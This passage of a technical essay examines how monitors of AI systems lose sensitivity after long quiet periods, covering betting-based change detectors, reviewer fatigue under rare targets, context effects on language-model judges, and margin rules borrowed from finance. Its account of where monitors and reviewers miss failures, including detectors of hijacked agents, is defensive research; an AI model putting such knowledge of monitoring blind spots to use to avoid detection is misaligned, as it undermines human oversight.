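Rebjock and colleagues tested the new rule on simulated data with anomaly rates from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10 observations, using 100 series of 20,000 observations at each rate. As anomalies became rarer, the older rules' detection rate fell towards zero, and their precision stayed "artificially high" only because they raised no alarms. The new rule still detected a substantial share of the anomalies, but with lower precision.

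Rebjock and colleagues also tested the new rule on a public dataset of server measurements, where it detected more anomalies than the older rules when the target was strict. But 4.16% of the dataset's time points were anomalous, so alpha-death was hardly a threat, and they say that public datasets contain unrealistically many anomalies. In a further simulation, the new rule's trade-off between precision and detection was similar to that of an ordinary fixed threshold. Unlike a fixed threshold, the new rule lets the operator state the target in advance without labelled data. It protects against a quiet period in roughly the same way as a cap on the threshold would.

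### Betting that something has changed

Test martingales accumulate evidence without requiring the operator to know what a failure looks like. They work like a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and places a bet before each new score arrives. Let r(t) be the share of harmless reference scores that lie below the new one. If nothing has changed, r(t) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so this bet is fair:

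> M(t) = M(t − 1) × (1 + η(t) × (r(t) − ½))

Here M is the gambler's wealth and η(t) is the size of the bet. When η(t) = 1, a score above 90% of the reference scores multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a score above only 10% of them multiplies it by 0.6.

A rule called Ville's inequality turns the wealth into an alarm. If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The reason is that a gambler who stopped at 20 and got there more than 5% of the time would expect to leave with more than the original stake, which is impossible in a fair game. A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs. (The plain sum from the first example is the logarithm of such a wealth, which is why its lifetime risk is so small.)

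This test also has the same weakness. In the example, a high score and an equally low one multiply the gambler's wealth by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. With a constant bet of η = 1, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.045 per harmless step. If a failure then raises the scores by one standard deviation, the logarithm rises by about 0.21 per step. After 4,000 quiet steps, the gambler would need about 860 steps to get back to the original stake and 14 more to reach 20. Liu and colleagues prove that for any constant bet, the expected delay grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period, except in special cases where the bet loses nothing on harmless data.

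### When new scores join the reference pool

The original version, the conformal test martingale, ranks each new score among all scores seen so far. This pool becomes a better reference as it grows, but a failure contaminates it. The failure's early scores enter the pool, so its later scores rank closer to the middle and eventually stop adding evidence.

Liu and colleagues' simulations show how much evidence a detector can lose when shifted scores contaminate its reference pool. Two detectors started with the same 1,000 harmless reference scores and then received 4,500 scores from a distribution that had already shifted by one standard deviation. By the end, the logarithm of the wealth was about 748 for the detector with a fixed reference set and 172 for the one with a growing pool. The detectors had raised alarms after only 24 and 31 steps, respectively, so contamination did little harm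 in this case. It matters more when the evidence is weak or the pool is small.

Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example of the more serious kind in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They ran 50 conformal test martingales on a classifier whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points when the mix of classes changed. When the change was present from the start, the martingales did not grow, because the shifted data were consistent with one another. When it came a little later, only a small fraction of the 50 detected it.

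Shaer, Bar, Prinster and Romano (2026) avoid contamination by comparing every new score with a reference set that never changes. This creates a difficulty of its own, because a finite sample only approximates the true distribution of harmless scores. If the sample happened to lie a little too low, ordinary scores would rank slightly too high, and a gambler could grow rich on that error alone. Their solution is to charge for every bet:

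> factor = 1 + κ × (η × (r − ½) − |η| × ε)

The margin ε is the largest plausible error in the reference ranks, and κ is a scaling constant that keeps the factor between 0 and 2. With 1,000 reference scores and 90% confidence, ε is about 3.9 percentage points. A bet then wins only if the ranks move away from the middle by more than ε.

The detector adjusts its bet, η, after every score with an online learning method. This is much better than keeping the bet constant, because η settles close to zero while nothing happens and the detector loses little wealth. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the logarithm of the median wealth at the moment of the change was between −1 and 0, so the detector had lost little wealth that it needed to recover. Detection was still delayed after a long quiet period, because the learning method needed many steps to move η away from zero.

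### Starting a new bet at every step

Liu and colleagues replace the single bet with many. They divide the initial wealth into shares, one for each possible starting time. They hold each share in cash until its starting time, then bet it without using earlier data. The share that starts just after a change has therefore lost nothing during the quiet period.

The test splits the wealth in each share between cash, a bet that scores have risen and a bet that they have fallen. The split is an average over all possible constant splits, weighted by how much each would have earned since the share's start. This technique, called the universal portfolio, comes from investment theory. It has no settings for the operator to tune, whereas the earlier detector needs four, including a warm-up period.

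Because there are infinitely many starting times and the shares have to add up to one, late shares are small:

> share starting at step s = ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2))

The first share is 37% of the wealth. The share that starts after 4,000 quiet steps is about 1/400,000, so it has to grow about eight-million-fold before it is worth 20 by itself. Wealth grows exponentially after a change. In the simulations, the best constant bet multiplied its wealth by about 1.3 per step, and at that rate the share would need roughly 60 steps. After a million quiet steps, the same calculation gives about 90 steps.

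The measurements fit this well. Liu and colleagues generated quiet periods of up to 4,000 scores, each followed by a shift of one standard deviation, and ran each case 100 times. All detectors used α = 5%.

| Quiet steps before the change | Restarting bets: median delay | Fixed reference, single learned bet | Growing pool |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| 200 | 43 | 44 | 50 |
| 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
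| 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |

The earlier fixed-reference detector's delay grew ninefold, by about 43 steps per 1,000 quiet steps. The new detector's delay more than doubled, but most of that increase came in the first 200 steps, and the delay stayed nearly flat afterward. After 4,000 quiet steps, the new detector found 90% of the changes within 72 steps, while the earlier one needed 245. The growing pool did only slightly worse than the fixed reference, so in these tests the slow learning of the bets hurt detection far more than contamination did.

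The new detector caught larger shifts about four times as fast after 4,000 quiet steps. When the scores drifted upwards gradually, it was 2.0 to 2.7 times as fast.

Liu and colleagues then tested the detectors on real images, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. They showed the classifier up to 8,000 clean photographs, followed by photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather effects or digital processing. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean photographs, the new detector took a median of 50.5 degraded images to raise an alarm, compared with 244.5 for the earlier fixed-reference version. It found 82% of the changes within 100 images, while the other two detectors found none in that time.

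The new detector did worse in two situations. After only 125 clean images, the earlier version was slightly faster (28 images against 33) because its warm-up had kept it from losing wealth. With only 100 reference images and quiet periods of up to 1,000 images, the growing pool detected every change, while the new detector missed about 8% within the 2,000 images that followed, because the small reference set's error margin was larger than some of the changes. A fixed reference set protects against contamination but never improves, so it has to be large from the start.

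The new detector raised a false alarm before the change in only 0.2% of the simulated runs with a sudden shift. The formally guaranteed overall limit is higher, at 14.5% with the simulation's settings rather than 5%, because it also has to allow for an unlucky reference set.

Memory is a more practical obstacle. The detector must track every starting time, and the faster of the two algorithms needed 7.8 gigabytes for 12,000 steps. Liu and colleagues estimate that a machine with 32 gigabytes could handle about 20,000 steps. At one score a minute, that would cover about two weeks, which is short for a quiet period.

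None of these betting detectors suits a failure that consists of a single event. One score can at most double the wealth, so a gambler who still has the original stake needs at least five extreme scores to reach 20. An operator who worries about one catastrophic action by a robot or an AI agent also needs an ordinary threshold on individual scores.

### Why some delay is unavoidable

A better method could not remove the remaining growth. Liu and colleagues prove that if a detector's chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, its delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the quiet period. This holds even for a detector that knows the distributions before and after the change. The argument runs as follows:

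1. Take the steps from t to 2t and divide them into m windows of d steps each.
2. The first alarm can fall into only one window. On harmless data, the probabilities for all the windows therefore add up to at most α, and at least one window has a probability of α/m or less.
3. Suppose a failure begins at the start of that window. If the detector is to be fast, it must now raise its alarm within the window with a fairly high probability, close to one half.
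4. The two situations differ only in the d scores inside the window. These scores must supply enough evidence to lift the probability from α/m to about one half, which takes an amount proportional to ln(m/α). Each score supplies a fixed amount on average, so d must grow with the logarithm of m, and hence of t.

Intuitively, a lifetime limit on false alarms has to be divided among all future moments, so the longer the monitor may run, the smaller each moment's share. The same arithmetic leaves LORD with little allowance for each test. The proof shows how the delay grows but is a poor guide to its size. For a shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 quiet steps, the main term of the bound is only about five steps, while the best measured delay was 54.

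The bound doesn't apply to CUSUM because CUSUM allows false alarms to keep occurring. An operator can compromise by restarting the test at fixed intervals, such as every quarter, an option that Ramdas and colleagues mention for their own procedure. With a 5% limit per quarter and a sound reference set, a betting detector would raise at most about one false alarm every five years on average, and no quiet period would affect the test for longer than three months. For severe failures, this seems better than a false-alarm limit that covers all time.

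### Which changes deserve an alarm

The detectors of Shaer and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues test whether ranks have moved up or down on average, so they can miss other kinds of change. If a failure adds very high and very low scores in equal numbers, the average rank stays in the middle and the detectors accumulate no evidence. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) confirms that the earlier fixed-reference detector has almost no power against such symmetric changes. A version that tests the spread of the ranks detects them, but the operator has to choose it in advance.

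Harmless changes cause the opposite problem. A martingale that tests whether anything has changed will also grow when a chatbot attracts users with different interests. Podkopaev and Ramdas stress that conformal test martingales do not in general separate harmful shifts from benign ones. An operator who gets an alarm every time the season changes has a strong reason to recalibrate on recent data, which brings back the risk of contamination.

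WATCH, which Prinster, Han, Liu and Saria published in 2025, tries to adapt to mild shifts while still testing for harmful ones. It bets against the weaker claim that the mix of inputs may have changed but the relation between inputs and correct outcomes has not. To allow for a changed mix, it gives more weight to past examples that resemble current inputs. If a medical model is used on more elderly patients than before, the weights shift towards elderly patients in the reference data, and the wealth should stay low as long as the model remains as accurate for similar patients. If that accuracy falls, the wealth grows. This reduces the need to recalibrate after harmless changes. However, testing the relation requires the correct outcomes, and in a quiet period an operator may have none for the failures that matter most.

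## How rarity changes the judgement of reviewers

When a monitor raises an alarm, a reviewer usually decides whether it was real, and rules that count failures treat that decision as the truth. If a long run of harmless events changes how reviewers judge, the threshold can move even though the failures and their scores stay the same. Experiments show that rarity can make people stricter or more lenient about what counts as a threat, depending largely on whether they learn the correct answers.

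### Which events get a label

Suppose 100 failures occur and the monitor raises an alarm on 49 of them. Reviewers recognise 32 of these as failures and dismiss the other 17 as harmless. Usually nobody looks at the 51 failures that raised no alarm. An operator who counts confirmed failures would therefore record 32 of the 100.

The 51 events have no label, so a rule that divides confirmed failures by all events counts them as harmless. The 17 failures that reviewers dismissed can do more damage, because they are now labelled harmless. If the operator adds dismissed alarms to the reference set, it will include real failures as examples of harmless behaviour.

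The missing labels for events below the threshold also hide the problem, because without them no one can measure what share of failures raised an alarm. Reviewers' verdicts show only what share of alarms were real.

Reviewers get used to the mix of cases in their own queue, which differs from the mix of all events. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when attacks made up 2% of the agents' runs, only 7.6% of one detector's alerts were real. When attacks made up 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% of alerts were real. The detector also flagged 39% of the harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks, compared with 12% of ordinary harmless runs. Harmless runs that resemble attacks are therefore overrepresented in the queue.

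### People miss rare targets more often

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known experiment on rare targets. People searched artificial baggage images for a target, and the experimenters varied the prevalence, which is the share of images that contain a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering the prevalence in later studies raised miss rates from about 10% to 30–40%.

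People could miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they now demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two:

> sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
>
> criterion: c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The hit rate is the psychologists' name for the detection rate, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The criterion works like an alarm threshold inside the reviewer's head, so a higher value means fewer reports of any kind. In this example, misses rise from 10% to 35% for each of the two reasons:

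| | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Targets common | 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Targets rare, stricter criterion | 35% | 1.5% | 2.56 | 0.90 |
| Targets rare, lower sensitivity | 35% | 35% | 0.77 | 0 |

Real data look much more like the second row. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a prevalence of about 50% and a low one, usually 2% to 5%. At low prevalence, the criterion was stricter by a standardised effect of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), where 0.8 counts as large. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which is compatible with zero.

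The true shift may be somewhat smaller than estimated. Small studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. The true shift is unlikely to be zero, though, because even the largest studies found one in the same direction.

Training does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions field miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but without a comparison at high prevalence, it is unclear how much of that is due to rarity.

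People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. They decide sooner that nothing is there and look directly at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at a target prevalence of 10% or 50% and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Someone reviewing an AI agent's log could similarly close the alarm after reading only the first few pages.

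A stricter criterion is sensible if all errors matter equally. With 10 targets in 1,000 images, the change from the first row of the table to the second cuts total errors from 100 to about 18. But if a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the same change raises the total harm from the equivalent of about 1,100 false alarms to 3,500. A manager who counts only errors would think the reviewer had improved.

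### When rarity widens the category

In 2018, Levari and colleagues reported an effect in the opposite direction. Participants judged items one at a time, on a continuum between two categories such as harmless and threatening. As threats became rarer, participants began to count milder cases as threats, an effect known as prevalence-induced concept change. By the end of a quiet year, a reviewer affected in this way might confirm minor oddities as failures.

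The two results come from different tasks, but the more important difference seems to be feedback. Levari and colleagues found the shift when nobody told participants whether their answers were right. Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of feedback directly in 2021, using similar tasks with and without it. People again widened the rare category when they got no feedback, but became stricter and missed more rare cases when they did.

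Caruso and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. When targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none. People who get no feedback notice only that they keep answering "no", and may start to doubt whether they would recognise a target.

Later studies support the first half of this account better than the second:

| Task with rare targets | With feedback | Without feedback |
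|---|---|---|
| Sorting items into two categories | stricter | category widens |
| Judging skin lesions | stricter | category widens slightly |
| Identifying cancerous blood cells | stricter | no reliable change |
| Spotting road hazards | more misses | no low-prevalence effect |
| Matching unfamiliar faces | more misses | no low-prevalence effect |

The two medical tasks resemble alarm review most closely, because people judge one case at a time instead of searching for an object. *How one block of trials influences the next* was a large online study using images of skin lesions. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested novices and experts on blood cells, and both groups became stricter with feedback. None of these experiments involved reviewers of AI alarms, so the size of the effect on those reviewers is unknown.

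Feedback also matters in visual search. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every image made the shift larger by 0.97, though the confidence interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). Summaries after a block of images had no reliable effect, but the evidence on summaries came from a single publication. The content of the feedback can reverse the result. In a breast-screening task run by Kunar and colleagues, people who received exaggerated reports of their misses became too ready to report cancer.

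Alarm reviewers often get more feedback about false alarms than about missed warnings. An investigator will probably tell them if they escalate a harmless event, but if they let a real warning pass, as OpenAI's responders did in June 2026, they may not find out for weeks, if ever. The breast-screening result suggests that feedback about false alarms alone would make reviewers less willing to escalate, although that experiment did not test this.

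A reviewer's criterion can also recover. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. People remained more willing to report targets after a burst ended, but they also raised more false alarms.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model that judges each alarm in a fresh prompt has no record of the quiet period. But operators often put many cases into one prompt or conversation to save money, and the other cases can influence the verdict on each one.

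*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) comes closest to repeating the prevalence experiments. Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to find the harmful sentences in long lists, where the share of harmful sentences ranged from 5% to 50%. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences when they were rare.

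The misses may reflect a stricter criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity. The models flagged roughly as many sentences as were harmful, and when those two numbers are equal, false alarms equal misses. With 10 harmful sentences among 200, a model could then wrongly flag at most 10 of the 190 harmless ones, or about 5%. When Llama 3 judged a hate-speech dataset one sentence at a time, it missed fewer harmful sentences but wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the models have a built-in expectation of how common harm is. But they did not measure the criterion separately, and long lists may just be harder to process.

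*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found the opposite tendency in several models that rated how relevant documents were to a search. The models gave the same documents higher scores after a run of irrelevant documents than after a run of highly relevant ones. By analogy, a borderline event might look worse to a model after a run of harmless ones, much as borderline cases did to people in the experiments by Levari and colleagues.

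Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, tried to reduce this contrast by telling models to adopt a personality, such as an emotionally stable one. The personality that worked best differed between models, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the ratings became more accurate.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested longer histories. Twelve models judged code, forum comments and meals after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly mixed. The history changed a model's most common answer in 15% of comparisons, and five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit interprets the average shift as a move towards "no", which meant rejecting the item. But a follow-up measured two models' answer probabilities and found that histories of mostly "yes" and mostly "no" both made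 "yes" more likely. The results therefore don't establish whether a run of harmless cases makes a model more lenient.

Neighbouring cases can affect a model's judgement even when nobody has arranged them to mislead it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, asked five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to rate 2,000 social-media comments in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions about harm, while renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed at most 6.5%. One model, Gemma-4, flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them singly and 31% when it judged them in batches. Its ranking of the comments was about as accurate in batches, so an operator who checked only the ranking would not notice the drop.

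Both Temkit and Xie and Alanwar recommend judging one item per prompt, at least when cases are ambiguous. This is a better remedy than any available for people, who can't forget earlier alarms. It would not help if the operator had trained the model on reviewers' verdicts from a quiet period, because the model could then have learned the reviewers' criterion. These experiments changed only the context, so they don't show how strong that effect would be.

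### How verdicts can move the threshold

Suppose a monitor processes ten million events a quarter, 100 of which are failures. Scores and costs are the same as in the earlier cost example, where a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The operator starts with the correct base rate. Reviewers confirm 65% of the real alarms, and investigators correct any false alarm that reviewers confirm by mistake. After each quarter, the operator re-estimates the base rate by dividing confirmed failures by all events, then recalculates the threshold that minimizes total cost.

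| Quarter | Estimated base rate | Threshold | Real alarms | False alarms | Confirmed failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.04 | 49 | 12,000 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 in 317,000 | 3.42 | 34 | 3,100 | 22 |
| 3 | 1 in 456,000 | 3.54 | 29 | 2,000 | 19 |
| 4 | 1 in 523,000 | 3.59 | 28 | 1,700 | 18 |
| Eventually | 1 in 573,000 | 3.62 | 27 | 1,500 | 17 |

The detection rate has dropped from 49% to 27%, and 100 failures still occur every quarter. The change looks like progress to the operator, who sees confirmed failures fall by almost half, the number of alarms fall by 87%, and the share of alarms that are real rise from 0.4% to 1.8%.

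Reviewers cause only part of the 22-percentage-point drop in the detection rate. In the earlier version of this loop, which counted every real alarm as a failure, the rate still fell to 35%. The missing labels therefore account for about 14 points of the drop, and the wrongly dismissed alarms account for the other eight.

In this example the loop slows and settles because there are always some confirmed failures. A service with a hundredth of the traffic would have a 73% chance of confirming no failures in the first quarter, and the resulting estimate of zero would switch the monitor off.

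The operator could correct the estimate by dividing the 32 confirmed failures by the detection rate and by the share of real alarms that reviewers confirm. This gives 32 / (0.49 × 0.65), or about 100. But the operator can't calculate either rate from the verdicts and would have to measure both separately, for example with inserted test cases.

Reviewers who began to count more events as failures would instead lower the threshold. Suppose they also confirmed 1% of the false alarms and no investigator corrected them. In the first quarter, this would add 120 mistaken confirmations to the 32 correct ones. The threshold would fall to 2.90 and the detection rate would rise to 54%. If this continued, the threshold would settle at about 1.94, where the monitor would catch 86% of failures but raise about 260,000 false alarms a quarter. Staff would almost certainly intervene before then, because they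 would notice an overflowing queue much sooner than a shortage of alarms.

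## Keeping severe events in the calibration data

Recent data from a quiet period contains no severe failures, so any estimate based on it doesn't account for them. This problem is best documented in financial regulation. Clearing houses used to calculate safety deposits from calm markets and then had to raise them suddenly in a crisis. EU rules now require them to limit such jumps. Monitors of AI systems can use the same principle, with some changes.

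### Deposits that shrink in calm markets

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract and bears the loss if either defaults. Each side pays it a deposit called initial margin, which should cover nearly any loss that could arise before the clearing house closes a defaulter's positions. A common way to set the margin is to calculate what the same positions would have lost on each of the last 500 trading days and take the 99th percentile of those losses.

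That percentile is close to the fifth-largest loss, so about five very bad days can raise the margin to crisis level. The margin falls again when those days leave the window two years later. *A comparative analysis of tools to limit the procyclicality of initial margin* (Murphy, Vasios and Vause, 2016) tracked the margin on one unchanging portfolio for four years and found that the highest was about 2.3 times the lowest. Economists call such margins procyclical because they rise when markets come under stress.

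Firms sometimes have only two hours to pay a higher margin, and those that fail to pay are usually in default. A firm short of cash may have to sell assets, which can move prices further and raise margins again. According to the *Review of the RTS with respect to the procyclicality of CCP margin* (2023) by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, initial margins surged when COVID-19 hit markets in March and April 2020. No EU clearing house had to start default procedures, but ESMA asked whether some of the increases had spread or worsened the shortage of cash. Margins rose sharply again in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and this time commodity traders were among those under pressure.

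Long calm spells may also make a crisis more likely. In *Learning from history*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) compiled data from 60 countries, covering up to 211 years. Prolonged low volatility predicted banking crises, even in data they had not used to fit their model, whereas the level of volatility itself did not. They attribute this to banks lending and borrowing too much when risk seems low. The 2016 version of *Learning from history* found little such influence on currency crises. An operator might similarly give an AI agent more permissions after a quiet year, which would make the next failure more harmful. A study of credit markets can't show how often that happens.

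### Three ways to keep a crisis in the calculation

Article 28 of EU Delegated Regulation 153/2013 requires clearing houses to use at least one of three tools:

1. Add a buffer of at least 25% to the calculated margin, which the clearing house can release temporarily when margins are rising significantly.
2. Give at least 25% weight to observations from stressed periods.
3. Keep the margin at or above the level that volatility over the past ten years would imply.

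Suppose daily losses are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in calm markets and 3 under stress. The table shows the 99% margin each method gives during a calm period. For the third tool, suppose also that one of the past ten years was stressed.

| Method | Margin in the calm | Chance that a loss exceeds it on the first stressed day | Later increase to the full stress margin |
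|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calm data only | 2.33 | 22% | 3.0-fold |
| 25% buffer | 2.91 | 17% | 2.4-fold |
| Ten-year floor | 3.12 | 15% | 2.2-fold |
| 25% weight on the stress margin | 3.49 | 12% | 2.0-fold |
| Stress data only | 6.98 | 1% | none |

Each tool has a weakness that would also matter for a monitor. A buffer helps only if the clearing house releases it in time. If the clearing house never releases it, the margin rises from 2.91 to 8.72, a larger increase than the rise from 2.33 to 6.98 without a buffer.

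The table applies the 25% weight to the margins, adding 75% of the calm margin to 25% of the stress margin. If the clearing house instead applies the weight to the data, so that a quarter of the days in the window are stressed, the 99th percentile is about 5.25. Murphy and colleagues describe both methods and chose to average the margins because that was simpler to adapt.

The average also fails when a crisis is worse than the one on record. If the standard deviation reached 4, the margin should be 9.31, but the average would give only 8.72. Murphy and colleagues show this happening to a dollar–yen position between November 1999 and August 2000. ESMA proposed that clearing houses ignore the stress margin whenever the ordinary margin is higher.

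The floor works only if the ten years include a crisis. Without one, the floor is 2.33 in the example and adds nothing. A longer lookback is more likely to include a crisis but gives it less weight. With one stressed year in twenty, the floor drops from 3.12 to 2.75. ESMA therefore wants clearing houses to keep the ten years and add extreme past movements separately, unless the ten years already contain them.

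ESMA submitted these proposals to the European Commission in July 2023, but the Commission does not seem to have adopted them as of late 2026. Amendments have changed other parts of the regulation. For example, the Commission's delegated regulation of 21 October 2022 introduced emergency collateral rules after energy prices rose, and another of 28 November 2023 extended them.

### What the tools achieve and cost

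Murphy and colleagues tested the tools on simulated markets, where they knew the true risk and could tell when a margin was too high or too low. They generated 1,000 paths of 12 years each for a portfolio typical of two large dealers. They used the first ten years of each path to set the tools' parameters and the last two to test the tools. Their main measure was the average size of large margin increases over 30 days.

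A 25% buffer reduced this measure by 24 percentage points when the clearing house started releasing the buffer at the 70th percentile of past margins. When the trigger was above the highest past margin, the buffer did not reduce the measure and still cost more. Even a floor at the 10th percentile of past margins reduced the measure by almost 10 percentage points. Higher floors reduced it further but required needlessly high deposits in calm periods.

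The stress weight also reduced large increases, but it left margins too low when the chosen stress period was too mild. Murphy and colleagues got better results from a variable weight, which starts at 50% in a completely calm market and falls to 25% as volatility rises to the level of the stress period. In the example, this weight would be about 40% during the calm spell, giving a margin of 4.17.

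ESMA ran a similar comparison using historical prices for 12 simple portfolios from six asset classes. Larger buffers reduced shortfalls, but increasing a buffer that was already very large helped less. ESMA found that no single rule for releasing the buffer was best for every product and crisis. Its simulation also chose the best release strategy with hindsight, so a real clearing house should expect a smaller benefit from a buffer.

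The Basel Committee's international capital rules for banks put more weight on stress. They calibrate the main measure of market risk, expected shortfall (the average of the worst losses), to a period of severe stress, as in the last row of the table. For risk factors with too little data for the bank's main model, a European Commission rule also bases expected shortfall on levels observed in a stress period, if there are enough observations. The EU has postponed the new capital requirements to 1 January 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation postponing application of FRTB* (2025). A requirement set this way hardly changes in calm periods, but in the example it costs three times as much as the calm margin on every ordinary day.

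### Where the comparison with monitors fails

A margin is a reserve against losses, so a calm period leaves it too small. When a monitor's threshold is based on recent scores, a calm period instead makes the monitor more sensitive, so copying the clearing houses' rule would reduce false alarms rather than misses.

That can still be worthwhile, because staff may overcorrect after a flood of false alarms. With a 25% weight on the older threshold, the rolling threshold in the earlier example would fall to 2.5 instead of 2, and the return of ordinary noise would cause about nine false alarms a day instead of 33. However, a failure scoring between 2 and 2.5 during the quiet period would no longer raise an alarm.

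The stressed data in this version must come from noisy but harmless periods, because the scores of past failures would mask new ones.

The comparison with margin works much better when the threshold depends on an estimated base rate, because a quiet period makes both the estimate and the margin too small. Suppose one event in 1,000 was a failure in the worst year on record, and the latest window contains no failures. Using only the latest window, the estimate is zero and the cost rule from the earlier example would switch the monitor off. Giving the worst year a 25% weight raises the estimate to 1 in 4,000, which produces a threshold of 1.96 and a detection rate of 85%.

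This protection increases losses if the true base rate has fallen. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the weighted rule leads to a loss of about 26,000 units per million events, compared with 6,300 for the best threshold. But if the rate is still 1 in 1,000, the weighted rule's loss is about 175,000 units, while the threshold suited to 1 in 100,000 would lead to a loss of 515,000.

Clearing houses can see from market prices each day how much a portfolio gained or lost, so a crisis is hard to overlook. But a severe failure of an AI system can go unnoticed, so the worst year on record should be chosen from years when people outside the monitoring team also looked for failures.

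### A permanent library of incidents

A monitor's closest equivalent to a set of historical crises is a library of confirmed incidents that are kept permanently. Each entry should contain the original record, such as the full conversation or the robot's sensor data, because a saved score becomes useless when the scoring model changes. The operator can then run the current monitor on every incident and see how many raise an alarm. The arithmetic below shows what such a library can and cannot establish, but not how well libraries work in practice.

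The share of library incidents that raise an alarm estimates the detection rate, but only roughly if the library is small. If a monitor catches all 20 incidents in its library, its true miss rate could still be as high as 13.9%, the limit given earlier for 20 trials without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of incidents, the monitor would have to catch about 300 independent incidents without a miss.

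How incidents enter the library matters even more, because a library filled mostly by the monitor's own alarms overstates its detection rate. Suppose 100 failures occur and the monitor catches 49. Customers report one failure in ten, whether or not it raised an alarm, so about five of the 51 misses also become known. The library then holds 54 incidents, of which the monitor caught 91%, although its true detection rate is 49%. The operator can avoid most of this bias by recording which incidents customers reported and calculating the rate only from those. That would leave about ten incidents, about half of which raised an alarm, so the estimate would be rough but no longer systematically too high.

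An overall detection rate can also hide the failures that matter most. A monitor that catches 95 minor incidents and misses all five severe ones has a detection rate of 95%. ESMA noticed a related problem in its simulation, where hypothetical scenarios irrelevant to some products could weaken the influence of severe historical ones. Reporting a separate detection rate for each kind of failure is safer, even if some rates rest on only a few cases.

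Invented cases can fill gaps in the library. Clearing houses use hypothetical scenarios this way when a product is too new to have been through a crisis. In ESMA's simulation, such scenarios raised margins and reduced shortfalls. The operator of a new AI agent could add staged failures, labelled as staged, until real ones are available.

### Why the library can't supply the base rate

The detection rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, so it doesn't depend on how many harmless events are in the data. An operator can't use a library of failures to estimate the base rate, which is how often failures occur, because the events were collected for being failures.

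Suppose an operator combines 100 library incidents with 10,000 recent harmless events and treats the mixture as ordinary traffic. Incidents then appear to make up about 1 in 100 events, although the true rate is 1 in 100,000. With the same scores and costs as before, the threshold falls from 3.04 to 0.73 and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.12% to 23%, or 2.3 million false alarms in a quarter with ten million events. Staff would soon raise the threshold, perhaps by far too much.

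The same error can enter through training. A scoring model trained on this mixture learns that one event in 101 is a failure, so the probabilities it produces are too high for real traffic. The operator can correct them by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and rescaling:

> true odds = model's odds × (true odds of a failure / odds of a failure in the training data)

If the model gives an event a 50% probability of being a failure, its odds are 1 to 1. The odds of a failure were 1 to 100 in the training data but are about 1 to 100,000 in real traffic, so the event's corrected odds are about 1 to 1,000. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, this event is on the borderline for raising an alarm. The correction assumes that failures and harmless events each look the same in the training data as in real traffic, and the true base rate has to come from a source other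 than the training data.

### Reserved places and shared incidents

Many monitors learn from a sample of limited size, and a random sample will contain few failures, if any. If 100 of ten million events are failures, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any. Reserving 200 places in the sample, 20 for each of ten kinds of failure, guarantees that all ten kinds stay in it and leaves only 2% fewer places for harmless events.

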